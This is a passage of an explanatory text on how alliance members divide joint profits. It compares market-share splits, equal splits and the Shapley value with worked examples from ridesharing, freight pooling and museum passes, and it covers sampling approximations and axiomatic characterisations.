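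| Trader | Savings lost if it left (€) | Received by pallets (€) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,311 | 1,264 |
| B | 1,721 | 611 |
| C | 930 | 193 |

The traders cannot each receive everything that would be lost without them, because those amounts add up to €3,962, more than there is to share. But the split by pallet count gives A 96% of its amount and C only 21%. Pooling is worthwhile because the smaller traders' trucks are half empty, and this split doesn't reward them for that. The Shapley value would give A €684.

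An allocation key can also disadvantage firms that were efficient before the alliance. In the classroom exercise, three companies reduce their total transport costs from €100 to €90. Company A ships 60% of the volume and used to pay €60, while B and C ship 20% each and used to pay €30 and €10.

| Company | Old cost (€) | Total cost shared by volume (€) | Saving shared by volume (€) | Total cost shared by old cost (€) |
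|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| B | 30 | 18 | 28 | 27 |
| C | 10 | 18 | 8 | 9 |

If the companies share the new total cost by volume, C pays 80% more than before, because it now helps to pay for B's expensive transport. Sharing the total cost corresponds to dividing the joint profit. If they instead share only the €10 saving by volume, C pays €8 and everyone is better off. Sharing the saving instead of the total cost therefore solves most of the problem, even though the split is still by volume.

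In the exercise, the recommended rule is to split the savings in proportion to old costs, which gives every company the same 10% reduction. The equivalent in Manhattan is to split the gain in proportion to stand-alone profit. Each firm would then gain 13.3%, or 1,840.7 for Uber, 386.2 for Lyft and 380.4 for Via. However, the firms must again estimate baselines, and a company that used to waste money on transport receives a larger saving because of it.

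### Past shares or current shares

The firms must also decide when to measure their market shares. The Manhattan shares come from a single Wednesday. Via's trips were concentrated in commuting hours, while Uber and Lyft were busiest in the evening, so a Saturday count would probably give Via a smaller share.

If the firms divide the joint profit by market share, Via has only a small margin, because it has 13.6% of the trips and needs 12.9% of the joint profit to match what it would earn alone. One percentage point of market share is worth 222 units when the firms divide the joint profit and 26 when they divide the surplus, so they have much less reason to dispute the trip count when they divide the surplus.

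The length of the accounting period can change the result even when the key and the months are the same. The Belgian traders could divide each day's saving by that day's pallets, or divide the savings of all eight weeks by the total number of pallets. Defryn and colleagues calculate that trader C would receive €361 and trader A €1,034 by the daily method, compared with €193 and €1,264 by the eight-week method.

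One week from their data explains the difference. A sent 123 of the 184 pallets that week, 99 of them on a single day in three full trucks. Those trucks had no room for the ten pallets B sent that day, so there was probably nothing to save. If the traders count the whole week's pallets, A has 67% of the total. Without that day, A has 24 of the remaining 75 pallets, or 32%. Dividing the savings daily takes more bookkeeping, but it divides each day's savings according to the pallets sent that day.

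Firms that fix the shares before the alliance starts avoid this counting. They already have the figures, and no member can change them afterwards by chasing customers. But over time, fixed shares match the members' contributions less closely. If Via lost half its passengers, it would still collect 13.6%, and a member that doubled its business would get no larger share. Current market shares reflect these changes, but the alliance itself may cause them, for example when passengers discover that all three apps offer the same pooled cars. An average over the last few years, recalculated annually, is a reasonable compromise.

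### Mixing the two rules

Firms that cannot agree on either rule can combine them. *On surplus-sharing in partnerships* (2016) studies a common type of agreement in investment and professional partnerships, in which the partners divide a fixed fraction of the surplus equally and the rest in proportion to their contributions. If the Manhattan firms divided half of their surplus equally and half by market share, Uber would gain 1,322.3, Lyft 673.1 and Via 611.8. The firms would still have to bargain over the fraction to divide equally. Uber would gain about 9 units more for each percentage point of the surplus that they moved from the equal part to the market-share part.

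These agreements can set a different fraction for years in which the surplus is negative, when the members' interests are reversed. Suppose the cost of running the Manhattan alliance left the three firms 300 units worse off than if they had worked separately. Under a market-share split, Uber would bear 204.3 of the loss and Via 40.8, while under an equal split each would bear 100. Uber would therefore prefer market shares in good years and an equal split in bad ones, and Via would prefer the opposite.

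## Calculating the Shapley value

Once the firms accept a value for every coalition, the Shapley value determines each firm's payment, so they have no such fraction to bargain over. With three firms, the calculation takes a few minutes.

### The six joining orders

Suppose Uber, Lyft and Via join the alliance one at a time, and each firm receives whatever its arrival adds to the total. If Uber joins first, it adds the 13,865.1 units it would earn alone. Lyft then raises the total to 18,150.0, adding 4,284.9, and Via raises it to 22,246.4, adding 4,096.4. These amounts depend on the order. Lyft adds only 2,909.0 if it joins first, because there are no other firm's passengers to match with its own. A firm's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it adds across all six possible orders.

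| Joining order | Uber adds | Lyft adds | Via adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Lyft, Via | 13,865.1 | 4,284.9 | 4,096.4 |
| Uber, Via, Lyft | 13,865.1 | 4,348.9 | 4,032.4 |
| Lyft, Uber, Via | 15,241.0 | 2,909.0 | 4,096.4 |
| Lyft, Via, Uber | 15,653.0 | 2,909.0 | 3,684.4 |
| Via, Uber, Lyft | 15,032.4 | 4,348.9 | 2,865.1 |
| Via, Lyft, Uber | 15,653.0 | 3,728.3 | 2,865.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14,884.9 | 3,754.8 | 3,606.6 |
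| Stand-alone profit | 13,865.1 | 2,909.0 | 2,865.1 |
| Gain | 1,019.8 | 845.8 | 741.5 |

Every row adds up to the joint profit of 22,246.4, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The gains are much closer to an equal split of the surplus, 869.1 each, than to a market-share split. Uber gets 150.8 more than an equal part, mostly at Via's expense, because either small firm gains more by pooling with Uber than the two small firms gain by pooling with each other.

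*Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* reports the same final values but different intermediate values. In its columns of marginal contributions, the rows for pairs contain the Shapley values of two-firm alliances. For Uber joining Lyft, the study lists 14,553.1, although Uber adds 15,241.0. Averaging the columns therefore does not reproduce the study's final values.

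### The formula and its weights

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical. The number of orders for n firms is n! (n factorial), which means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Four firms have 24 orders and ten have 3,628,800. But many orders repeat the same marginal contribution, because what a firm adds depends on who is already there and not on the sequence in which they arrived. The usual formula groups these repeats together. The Shapley value of firm i is the sum, over every coalition S that does not include i, of

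[s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of firms in S. The second bracket is firm i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which firm i arrives to find exactly the members of S already there: they could have arrived in s! different sequences, and the firms still to come can follow in (n − s − 1)! sequences.

With three firms, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining each of the two possible single partners, and 1/3 for joining last. Uber's Shapley value is then

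13,865.1/3 + 15,241.0/6 + 15,032.4/6 + 15,653.0/3 = 14,884.9.

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) gives the same formula in a form that is easier to remember. A firm is equally likely to arrive in any position, so its Shapley value is the mean of its average contributions at each position. Uber adds 13,865.1 when it is first, 15,136.7 on average when it is second, and 15,653.0 when it is last. The mean is again 14,884.9.

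The weights determine how much an error in each coalition's value affects a firm's Shapley value. With ten firms, a firm's stand-alone profit has a weight of 1/10, as does the profit it adds when it joins last. Its contributions to the 126 different groups of five it might join have a combined weight of 1/10, or 1/1,260 each. A trustee with limited time should therefore take most care over the values of the single firms, the full alliance, and the alliance with one member missing.

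An error in the joint profit changes every firm's Shapley value by the same amount. If the Manhattan model overstates the joint profit by 1%, or 222 units, each firm's value is 74 too high. Overstating what a pair could earn together benefits the pair at the expense of the third firm. A 1% overstatement for Uber and Lyft gives each of them 30 more units and takes 60 from Via, which is 8% of Via's gain. Two firms that supply the estimate for their own pair therefore both benefit from overstating it.

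### Splitting each group's extra gain

A shorter calculation gives the same values without using joining orders. It splits each pair's gain from pooling equally between the two members. The three pair gains add up to 3,362.5, but the surplus of all three firms is only 2,607.2. The difference of −755.3 is the three-way correction, and each firm bears a third of it.

| Source of the gain | Amount | Uber | Lyft | Via |
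|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft | 1,375.90 | 687.95 | 687.95 | – |
| Uber and Via | 1,167.30 | 583.65 | – | 583.65 |
| Lyft and Via | 819.30 | – | 409.65 | 409.65 |
| All three | −755.30 | −251.77 | −251.77 | −251.77 |
| Total gain | 2,607.20 | 1,019.83 | 845.83 | 741.53 |

The correction is negative because the pair gains overlap. An Uber passenger may have one good match on Lyft and another on Via, but can share only one car. Adding up the pair gains counts that passenger's saving twice.

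Game theorists call these amounts *Harsanyi dividends*, after the economist John Harsanyi. A coalition's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it, so a single firm's dividend is its stand-alone profit. A firm's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends of every coalition it belongs to, each divided by the number of firms in that coalition, as *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) sets out. This extends Nalebuff's pizza argument to larger groups. A coalition's dividend disappears if any member is missing, so all members have an equal claim to it.

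The example of the lecturer's three hosts provides a quick check of this method. New York and Boston together save 120, Boston and Chicago save 90, and New York and Chicago save 60. All three together save 180, so the correction is 180 − 270 = −90, or −30 each. New York gets 60 + 30 − 30 = 60, Boston gets 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 and Chicago gets 45 + 30 − 30 = 45, the same as before.

With ten firms, this method requires calculating 1,023 dividends instead of averaging over 3.6 million arrival orders. It is also easier to defend in a meeting, because Via's managers can see that they receive half of what Via and Uber gain as a pair, and can dispute that figure. An average over hypothetical arrival orders gives them no such figure to examine.

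### Dividing the surplus by the wrong percentages

*Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* calculates the Shapley values and converts them into percentages of the total: 66.9% for Uber, 16.9% for Lyft and 16.2% for Via. It then mistakenly proposes using those percentages to divide the additional profit from cooperation.

| Gain from cooperating | Uber | Lyft | Via |
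|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value minus stand-alone profit | 1,019.8 | 845.8 | 741.5 |
| Surplus divided 66.9 : 16.9 : 16.2 | 1,744 | 440 | 423 |

The proposal raises Uber's gain by 71% and cuts Lyft's nearly in half. Uber's Shapley value of 14,884.9 includes 13,865.1 in profit it would have earned alone. The proposal counts that profit twice, since Uber first keeps it and then gets a larger share of the surplus because of it.

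If a trustee collects the whole joint profit of 22,246.4 and pays out 66.9%, 16.9% and 16.2%, each firm receives its Shapley value, apart from rounding. If the firms keep their stand-alone profits and divide only the surplus, the correct percentages are 39.1%, 32.4% and 28.4%. A contract that uses percentages therefore has to specify which amount they apply to.

The study also notes that its percentages are close to the firms' market shares. They are bound to be fairly close, because stand-alone profit makes up 88% of the joint profit, and the two larger firms' shares of that stand-alone profit are close to their shares of the trips. The similarity is therefore weak evidence of who creates the surplus.

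Fixed percentages also depart from the Shapley value when the firms earn more than forecast. Suppose the three firms together earn 300 units more than the model predicted, while the estimates for smaller coalitions stay the same. The Shapley value gives each firm 100 more, whereas fixed percentages would give Uber 201 more and the other two about 50 each. The firms can avoid this by writing the coalition values into the contract and recalculating the split when the year's accounts are complete.

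### When the firms share one fixed cost

Most of the calculation is unnecessary for some alliances because of how their gain arises. The simplest case is an alliance that replaces several facilities with one.

Suppose each firm i earns r(i) before paying for a facility that costs F, and any coalition needs only one facility. Alone, the firm earns r(i) − F. In any joining order, the first firm brings its r(i) minus the cost of the facility, and every later firm brings its full r(i), because the facility is already there. A firm comes first in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is

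r(i) − F/n.

Each firm therefore pays an equal share of the cost of the one facility. The firms used to pay for n facilities and now pay for one, so the surplus is (n − 1) × F. Each firm gains (n − 1) × F/n, which is an equal share of the surplus.

Suppose three banks each need a counter costing 90 and would earn 200, 150 and 100 before that cost. Alone they earn 110, 60 and 10. With one shared counter they earn 360 together, and the Shapley value gives each bank 60 more than it would earn alone. The gains are equal even if the largest bank has twice as many customers at the counter as the smallest, because each bank would otherwise have had to pay for a whole counter. Costs that rise with use, such as the staff time each customer takes, belong in r(i), so every bank still pays its own.

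The rule fails if a bank is too small to run a counter alone. If the third bank would earn only 60 before the 90 cost of its own counter, it would close its branch and earn nothing, so sharing a counter would not save it the full 90. The surplus is then 150, and the Shapley value gives the two larger banks a gain of 55 each and the third bank 40.

Under the Shapley value, firms that need the same facility split its cost equally, but firms that need facilities of different sizes pay different amounts. Littlechild and Owen worked out these amounts in 1973 for airport runways, where large aircraft need a longer strip than small ones. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* gives their formula, which splits the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the airlines that need it. If three airlines need runways costing 30, 60 and 90, all three share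 the first 30, the two that need longer runways share the next 30, and the one that needs the longest pays the last 30 alone, so they pay 10, 25 and 55.

### When value grows with the square of the customers

Splitting the joint profit by market share gives each firm its Shapley value when a coalition's value is proportional to the square of its number of customers. This happens if every pair of customers is equally likely to make a useful match, because doubling the number of customers roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs.

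Let firm i have x(i) customers and the whole alliance X. A coalition's value is the square of its total customers. Expanding the square for the full alliance gives each firm's own x(i)², plus 2 × x(i) × x(j) for every two firms i and j. There are no terms with three firms in them, so there is no three-way correction. Each firm keeps its own square and takes half of every pair term:

x(i)² + x(i) × (everyone else's customers) = x(i) × X.

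The joint profit is X², so the firm's part of it is x(i)/X, its market share.

With 60, 30 and 10 customers, the joint profit is 10,000 and the firms receive 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000. Alone they would have earned 3,600, 900 and 100. The smallest firm's income rises tenfold and the largest firm's by two thirds, but the largest firm has the biggest absolute gain, 2,400.

The market-share split can be close to the Shapley value even if value does not grow with exactly the square of the number of customers. If value grows with customers to the power 1.5, the Shapley value gives the same three firms 61.1%, 29.5% and 9.4% of the joint profit. But a small difference in a firm's share of the joint profit can be large compared with its gain from cooperating. In Manhattan, Via would gain 160.4 under a market-share split of the joint profit and 741.5 under the Shapley value.

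The square rule describes Manhattan poorly. Under it, Lyft, with 18.3% of the trips, could earn only 3.3% of the joint profit on its own, but the model's estimate is 13.1%. The city has so many passengers that even a small platform finds most of its matches without help.

The half-and-half division of pair terms holds more generally. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) considers players joined by links of different worth, where a coalition earns the total worth of the links between its members. Each player's Shapley value is half the total worth of its links. Similarly, the per-ride rule in Manhattan, which halves the saving on any ride that two firms share, would give the Shapley value if firms that left the alliance could run only the rides in the joint plan that involved no one else. Uber would in fact match its stranded passengers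 with one another, so it would do better outside the alliance than this assumes. Its gain is therefore about 760 under the per-ride rule, compared with 1,019.8 under the Shapley value calculated from the real coalition values.

Many alliances pool two things, such as passengers and drivers, and can calculate the sharing key from each firm's share of both. If a coalition's value is its passengers multiplied by its drivers, the same expansion gives each firm a fraction of the joint profit equal to the average of its passenger share and its driver share. A firm with 60% of the passengers and 20% of the drivers receives 40%.

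Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, works out a wider version with small landowners who pool their fields and their labour. The harvest rises in proportion to the land, and with labour along a curve that may flatten out. Each owner's share of the harvest is close to a weighted average of their share of the land and their share of the labour, and the weights depend on the shape of the curve. Land and labour count equally if the harvest keeps rising steadily as workers are added, but land counts for more if a few workers can produce nearly the whole harvest. Partners who disagree about whether to divide profits by equipment or by staff could settle the weights by estimating such a curve, though they would have to agree on the estimate.

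### When customers buy one pass

Museums in many cities sell a joint pass that admits a visitor to all of them for a few days. Ginsburgh and Zang (2003) studied how to divide the income in *The Museum Pass Game and its Value*, after the Brussels museum council brought them the question. They define a coalition's value as the income from buyers who visited only museums in that coalition. A buyer who visited only museums A and B counts towards every coalition that contains both, but not towards A alone.

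The Shapley value then splits each buyer's payment equally among the museums that buyer visited. Suppose a buyer paid €30 and visited three museums. If the museums join the group in random order, the group gains the €30 only when the last of those three joins. Each is equally likely to be last, so each receives €10 on average. Museums the buyer did not visit add nothing to this payment and receive none of it. A museum's total is the sum of its shares from all buyers.

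Suppose 100 people buy the €30 pass. Fifty visit only museum A, 30 visit A and B, and 20 visit A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of visits | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Each payment split among the museums visited | €2,150 | €650 | €200 |
| All income split by visits | €1,765 | €882 | €353 |

Splitting all the income by visits moves €385 away from A. Half of the buyers came only for A, but part of their money goes to museums they never entered. Ginsburgh and Zang make this objection to the visits rule, and also object that it ignores which museums attract buyers who then visit others. They found pass programmes with worse rules, including some where a successful special exhibition at one museum raised payments to the others.

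The museums need only a record of where each pass was used. Fifty museums can form more than a quadrillion coalitions, but the rule doesn't require an estimate for any of them. Ginsburgh and Zang suggest the same method for an internet service whose subscribers download files from many suppliers.

The weak point of the coalition values is the assumption that a buyer who visited A, B and C would be lost if any of the three left the scheme. If the 20 visitors who went to all three bought the pass for A and visited C because it was free, C adds nothing to the income, yet it receives €200. The museums cannot tell this from the record of visits, but they could find out by surveying buyers, at some expense. Ginsburgh and Zang propose a weighted version that could account for some differences between museums, such as the size and importance of their collections or their distance from the centre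 of town.

*"The Museum Pass Game and its Value" Revisited* (2004) proposes instead that the museums treat the pass as a bankruptcy problem, in which several creditors have claims on a sum too small to pay them all. A natural claim for a museum is what its pass visitors would have paid at the door. This approach takes ticket prices into account, whereas splitting each payment equally gives a museum charging €20 and one charging €5 the same amount from a buyer who visits both.

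An alliance that gains in more than one way can combine these special cases, because Shapley values calculated for separate sources of profit add up. Suppose the Manhattan firms also replaced three control rooms, each costing 300, with one. That would save another 600, or 200 per firm, and raise the firms' gains to 1,219.8, 1,045.8 and 941.5. The trustee can add the amounts like this as long as neither saving affects the other.

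### Alliances with many members

Most alliances fit none of the special cases exactly, and the number of coalition values doubles with each added member. If a freight trustee's software takes one minute to plan the routes for a coalition, the calculation takes about 17 hours for ten members and two years for twenty.

The calculation is shorter when some members are alike. Shapley's 1967 paper gives an example with one landlord and a number of identical labourers, where the size of the crop depends only on the number of labourers. The landlord's marginal contribution is the crop that the labourers who arrived earlier can produce on the land, so the landlord's Shapley value is the average of the crops with no labourers, one labourer, two labourers and so on. If there are nine labourers and each adds 10, this is the average of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, which is 45, or half of the crop. The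 calculation needs nine crop figures instead of 1,023 coalition values. An alliance of one terminal owner and nine similar hauliers could use the same shortcut.

When the members differ too much for this, the trustee can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of joining orders. Castro, Gómez and Tejada describe the method in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). A computer shuffles the firms into a random order, calculates the value of the group after each arrival, and records what each firm added. It repeats this for many orders and averages the results. One order of twenty firms requires twenty coalition values and gives one observation per firm. The firms' additions in each order sum to the joint profit, so the estimated payments do too, whatever the sample size.

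Maleki and colleagues calculate how many orders are enough. If a firm's marginal contributions all lie within a range r, the number of orders that keeps the error below ε, except with probability δ, is

r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of firms does not appear in this formula. A shipper that used to spend 100 on transport can add between 0 and 100 to a group's savings, if it could keep its own vans and carrying its goods never makes the rest of the work cheaper. To estimate its Shapley value within 5, with 95% confidence, a trustee needs to sample 738 orders. For twenty such shippers, that means at most 14,760 route plans, or ten days of computing instead of two years. The 95% confidence applies to each shipper separately, and making it hold for all twenty at once takes 1,337 orders.

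An error of 5 is large, however, if the shipper's saving is only 15. Cutting the error to 1 takes 25 times as many orders and up to 368,900 plans, more than a third of the number needed for the exact calculation. The guarantee requires so many orders because it allows for the worst case, in which a shipper sometimes adds 0 and sometimes 100. If the additions typically vary by only about 10 around their average (a standard deviation of 10), the usual statistical approximation suggests that about 385 orders would bring the error below 1. Castro, Gómez and Tejada rely on an approximation of this kind. Maleki and colleagues object that it is exact only for infinitely many samples, and that nobody can say how far off it is for a finite number.

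Trustees can check how much an estimate varies by repeating the whole procedure. Saavedra-Nieves (2022) does this in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games* for 190 municipalities in Galicia, in north-western Spain, that would have to share a 40% cut in milk production. The quotas come from a rule closely related to the Shapley value, in which municipalities arrive in random order and each takes its full claim until the milk runs out. Over 100 repeated estimates, the quota for A Pastoriza, the largest producer, ranged from 52,425 to 52,499 tonnes, a spread of about 0.14%.

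Sampling gives less reassuring results when many members each have a small share. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* tests a case with 100 players and a total of at most 1 to divide, so the average player gets no more than 0.01. With 100,000 sampled orders, the error is still 0.00079, about 8% of that average. A method that uses the case's special structure is more than 2,000 times as accurate with less than a two-thousandth of the arithmetic, so looking for such structure before sampling is worthwhile.

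In a simple sample, chance decides how often each firm comes first or last, which causes much of the error. Trustees can also remove this part of the error with *stratified sampling*, which estimates a firm's average contribution separately for each position and then averages the positions. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes the procedure. In Manhattan, Uber always adds 13,865.1 when it is first and 15,653.0 when it is last, so those positions need one calculation each. Only the middle position varies, where Uber adds either 15,241.0 or 15,032.4. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues report average gains of around 30% over simple sampling in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*.

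Sampling can also treat identical firms differently. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) divides the credit for a search for new materials among seven data sources, two of which have the same Shapley value. Their sampled estimates will usually differ slightly, however many orders are sampled. A trustee who knows that two members are interchangeable should pay each the average of their two estimates. The members should also agree on the random orders before anyone sees the results, because otherwise someone could keep redrawing the sample until it favoured them.

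Using more orders does not correct errors in the coalition values. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) studies this second source of error for participants who contribute data. Each new sample from the same sources produces different coalition values and so a different Shapley value. The Manhattan values, for example, would be different on a Saturday. A trustee can calculate the coalition values for several days and add them up before dividing. Since Shapley values add up across days, each firm receives the same total as it would if each day's profit were divided separately. Dividing by pallets, as the Belgian fruit traders did, does not guarantee equal totals under the two methods.

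## The principles behind the three rules

Adding up across days is one of four properties that, together, only the Shapley value has. An *axiom* is a property that theorists require a division rule to have in every case, and an *axiomatic characterisation* is a proof that exactly one rule satisfies a given list of axioms. The proof cannot show that the axioms are fair, but a firm that accepts the coalition values can consistently object to its payment only by rejecting at least one axiom.

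Neyman (1989) proves in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms need only hold for the alliance in question, the smaller alliances inside it, and whatever results from adding and subtracting their coalition values. This answers most of the objection Uber could raise to requiring the axioms in every case, which is that a rule's results for three imaginary banks should not matter in Manhattan.

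### Shapley's four axioms

- *Full distribution*: the payments add up to the joint profit.
- *Symmetry*: two firms that would add the same amount to every coalition they could join receive the same payment.
- *Null player*: a firm whose joining never changes any coalition's value receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the firms cooperate in two unrelated activities, each receives the same total whether they divide the two profits separately or together.

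In 1953, Shapley listed only three axioms. One of them, as the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* states it, requires that if the members of some group T account for everything that any coalition earns, they together receive v(T). This covers both full distribution and the null player.

An alliance of Uber, Lyft and Via illustrates why the four axioms leave only one rule. A coalition earns 12 if it contains both Lyft and Via, and nothing otherwise. Uber adds nothing to any coalition, so it is a null player and receives nothing. Lyft and Via are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts. Since the full 12 must be distributed, each receives 6.

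Any set of coalition values is a sum of simple alliances like this one, and Manhattan's is a sum of seven. Every coalition containing Uber earns 13,865.1 in one of them, every coalition containing both Uber and Lyft earns 1,375.9 in another, and so on, ending with −755.3 for all three firms together. These amounts are called Harsanyi dividends. The first three axioms determine each firm's share in each simple alliance, and by additivity the firm's Shapley value is the sum of its seven shares.

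This proof relies heavily on additivity, which is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a principle of fairness because it sounds more like a bookkeeping rule.

### Paying firms only for what they add

Young characterised the Shapley value in 1985 without using additivity or the null player axiom. He replaced both with *strong monotonicity*, which compares two sets of coalition values for the same firms. If a firm's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one set as in the other, its payment must be at least as large too (Casajus and Huettner, 2013, *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*). Only the Shapley value satisfies full distribution, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

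The null player axiom follows from these three. A null player adds zero to every coalition, just as it would in an alliance that earns nothing. In that alliance every firm receives zero, by symmetry and full distribution. Since the null player's contributions are the same in both cases, its payment must also be the same, which is zero.

Strong monotonicity also means that a firm's payment depends only on its own marginal contributions. Suppose Lyft and Via find a way to save another 100 units whenever both are in a coalition. Uber still adds what it added before, so its Shapley value stays the same, and Lyft and Via gain 50 each. Uber would get 33.3 of the new saving under an equal split of either the joint profit or the surplus, and 68.1 under a market-share split. It would lose that money if the saving disappeared, even though its own contributions had not changed.

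Roger Myerson's 1980 characterisation of the Shapley value, which *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) builds on, needs only full distribution and *balanced contributions*. The second axiom requires that Uber lose as much if Via leaves as Via loses if Uber leaves, and the same must hold for every pair of firms. In Manhattan, Via's departure would cut Uber's Shapley value from 14,884.9 to 14,553.1, and Uber's departure would cut Via's from 3,606.6 to 3,274.8, a loss of about 332 for each. This is probably the easiest characterisation to argue for in a negotiation, because neither firm can say that its threat to leave deserves more weight.

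### One axiom away from an equal split

Splitting the joint profit equally satisfies three of Shapley's four axioms and fails only the null player axiom. If a fourth company with no passengers joined the Manhattan alliance, it would still receive 5,561.6.

*Null or nullifying players* (van den Brink, 2007) replaces the null player with a *nullifying player*, a firm whose presence reduces any coalition's profit to zero. A carrier under sanctions might be one, if banks blocked every payment to any group that included it. Van den Brink's axiom requires that a nullifying player receive nothing. The equal split of the joint profit is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with full distribution, symmetry and additivity.

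The proof again breaks the coalition values into simple pieces, but this time one coalition in each piece earns its value and all the others earn nothing. In the piece where Lyft and Via earn 6,593.4 as a pair, every coalition containing Uber earns nothing, so Uber is a nullifying player and receives nothing. Lyft and Via are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares of what all three firms earn together, which in this piece is also nothing. Six of the seven pieces give every firm zero in this way. In the seventh, only the full alliance earns anything, and the three firms are interchangeable, so each receives a third of 22,246.4.

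A nullifying player is a firm that reduces the profit of any group it joins to zero. No rule can pay nothing both to such a firm and to a firm that adds nothing while keeping the other three axioms, even though the two requirements seem equally harmless. Suppose A and B earn 12 together and nothing alone, and C is a nullifying player. The Shapley value charges C 4 and pays A and B 2 each, although the three together earn nothing. The equal split gives each firm zero.

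Casajus and Huettner use a milder kind of spoiler to reach the equal split of the surplus. When a *dummifying player* joins a coalition, the members earn only their stand-alone profits. A firm that refuses to share any data might have this effect. The axiom gives such a firm its stand-alone profit. This leads to the equal split of the surplus because profits can be separated into stand-alone profits and gains from cooperation. In the first part, every firm is a dummifying player and keeps what it earns. In the second part, every stand-alone profit is zero, so a dummifying player is the same as a nullifying player, and van den Brink's result gives each firm an equal share of the gains.

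All three rules can also be put in Young's form. Full distribution and symmetry stay in place, and only the monotonicity axiom changes:

| What must not fall | As long as none of these falls | The only rule left |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's payment | its marginal contributions | Shapley value |
| A firm's payment | the values of the coalitions it belongs to | equal split of the joint profit |
| A firm's gain over its stand-alone profit | the surpluses of the coalitions it belongs to | equal split of the surplus |

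The rules disagree when some members could earn more outside the alliance than before. Suppose Lyft and Via could save another 100 units as a pair, using matches that the full alliance already makes, so the joint profit stays the same. The Shapley value moves 33.3 units from Uber to the other two, while both equal splits leave the payments unchanged. Uber can point out that no coalition it belongs to has become worse, and Lyft and Via can reply that they now need Uber less. An alliance that finds Uber's argument more convincing has a reason to split equally.

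### Blend-in fairness

Dimitrov and Sun (2025), in *Blend-in fairness and equal split*, start from research on collectivist cultures, where people care more about fitting in with a group than about standing out from it. Their axiom, *blend-in fairness*, applies to alliances in which larger groups always earn at least as much as their parts. It requires a member to receive the same payment in two such alliances if their coalition values are the same apart from the member's stand-alone profit and the names of the other members.

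In their example, a foreign investor has 100 and can double whatever it invests. The government lets it invest everything if it works with at least one local partner. Alone, it may invest 40 in one version and 30 in the other, so it would end up with 140 or 130. Two local investors have 10 and 20 and no technology of their own. Together, the three end up with 260 in either version.

Under blend-in fairness, the foreign investor must receive the same amount in both versions. The Shapley value violates this axiom because it pays the investor 195 when the investor could make 140 alone, but 191.7 when the investor could make 130 alone. The equal split pays the investor 86.7 in both versions.

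The axiom is weak alone, since even a rule that gives everything to one named member satisfies it. Dimitrov and Sun add additivity, an equal split when all members are interchangeable, and nothing for a null player when the joint profit is zero. The equal split of the joint profit is the only rule that satisfies all these conditions. They note that people in experiments do give something to null players, which is a point in favour of dropping the full null player axiom. But in the example the foreign investor receives much less than it could make alone. A company with shareholders probably would not accept that, though friends might for the sake of the group.

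### Why a market-share split survives mergers

These axioms cannot lead to a market-share split, because coalition values do not include market shares. Under symmetry, two firms with identical contributions receive the same payment, however many customers each has. Lyft and Via are close to this case because their stand-alone profits are almost equal, but a market-share split of the joint profit gives Lyft a third more than Via.

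The arguments for proportional division therefore start from different information. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) consider an amount to divide among members who each have a claim, such as a number of customers. A rule is *merging-splitting-proof* if members can't change the total they receive by merging or splitting. They prove that with at least three possible members, proportional division is the only merging-splitting-proof rule that pays out the full amount and never pays a negative amount.

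Suppose all the firms except Uber merge into one. Their total payment cannot change, so Uber's cannot either. Uber's payment must therefore depend only on how many customers it has, the total number of customers and the amount to divide. If Uber then splits into two companies with x and y customers, their payments must add up to the payment for x + y customers. When payments are never negative, this is possible only if they are proportional to the number of customers. Because the full amount is distributed, the payment per customer is that amount divided by the total number of customers.

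Hervé Moulin's 1987 characterisation covers equal and proportional sharing together. His members differ only in their stand-alone profits and share a surplus. He uses four axioms:

- *Separability*: how the members of a group divide their total depends only on that total and on their own stand-alone profits.
- *No advantageous reallocation*: no group gains by shifting stand-alone profit among its members.
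- *Additivity*: dividing the surplus in two parts, with the same stand-alone profits each time, gives the same result as dividing it at once.
- *Path independence*: the result is also the same if each member's first payment counts as part of its stand-alone profit when they divide the second part.

A rule that satisfies any three of these axioms must divide the surplus either equally or in proportion to stand-alone profit. Requiring any two of the axioms allows a family of compromises between those two rules.

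The earlier pair of firms, with stand-alone profits of 6 and 2 and a surplus of 2, illustrates what the axioms exclude. If the firms divide half of the surplus equally and half in proportion to stand-alone profit, firm A gains 1.25. If they apply the same rule to two instalments of 1, adding the first gains to their stand-alone profits before dividing the second, A gains 1.243. The mixed rule therefore fails path independence, but the difference is so small that I would not expect a partnership to care.

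Ju and colleagues show that, for three or more members, mixed rules, which divide a fixed fraction equally and the rest in proportion to claims, are the only rules that meet a longer list of conditions. No group can gain by moving claims among its members, and no member can gain by giving away part of its claim. Members with identical claims receive the same amount, and no payment is negative. The division does not depend on the currency or on whether it is paid in instalments. Investment and professional partnerships that split part of the surplus equally and part by contribution can use this result to justify their rule.

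### What happens when Lyft and Via merge

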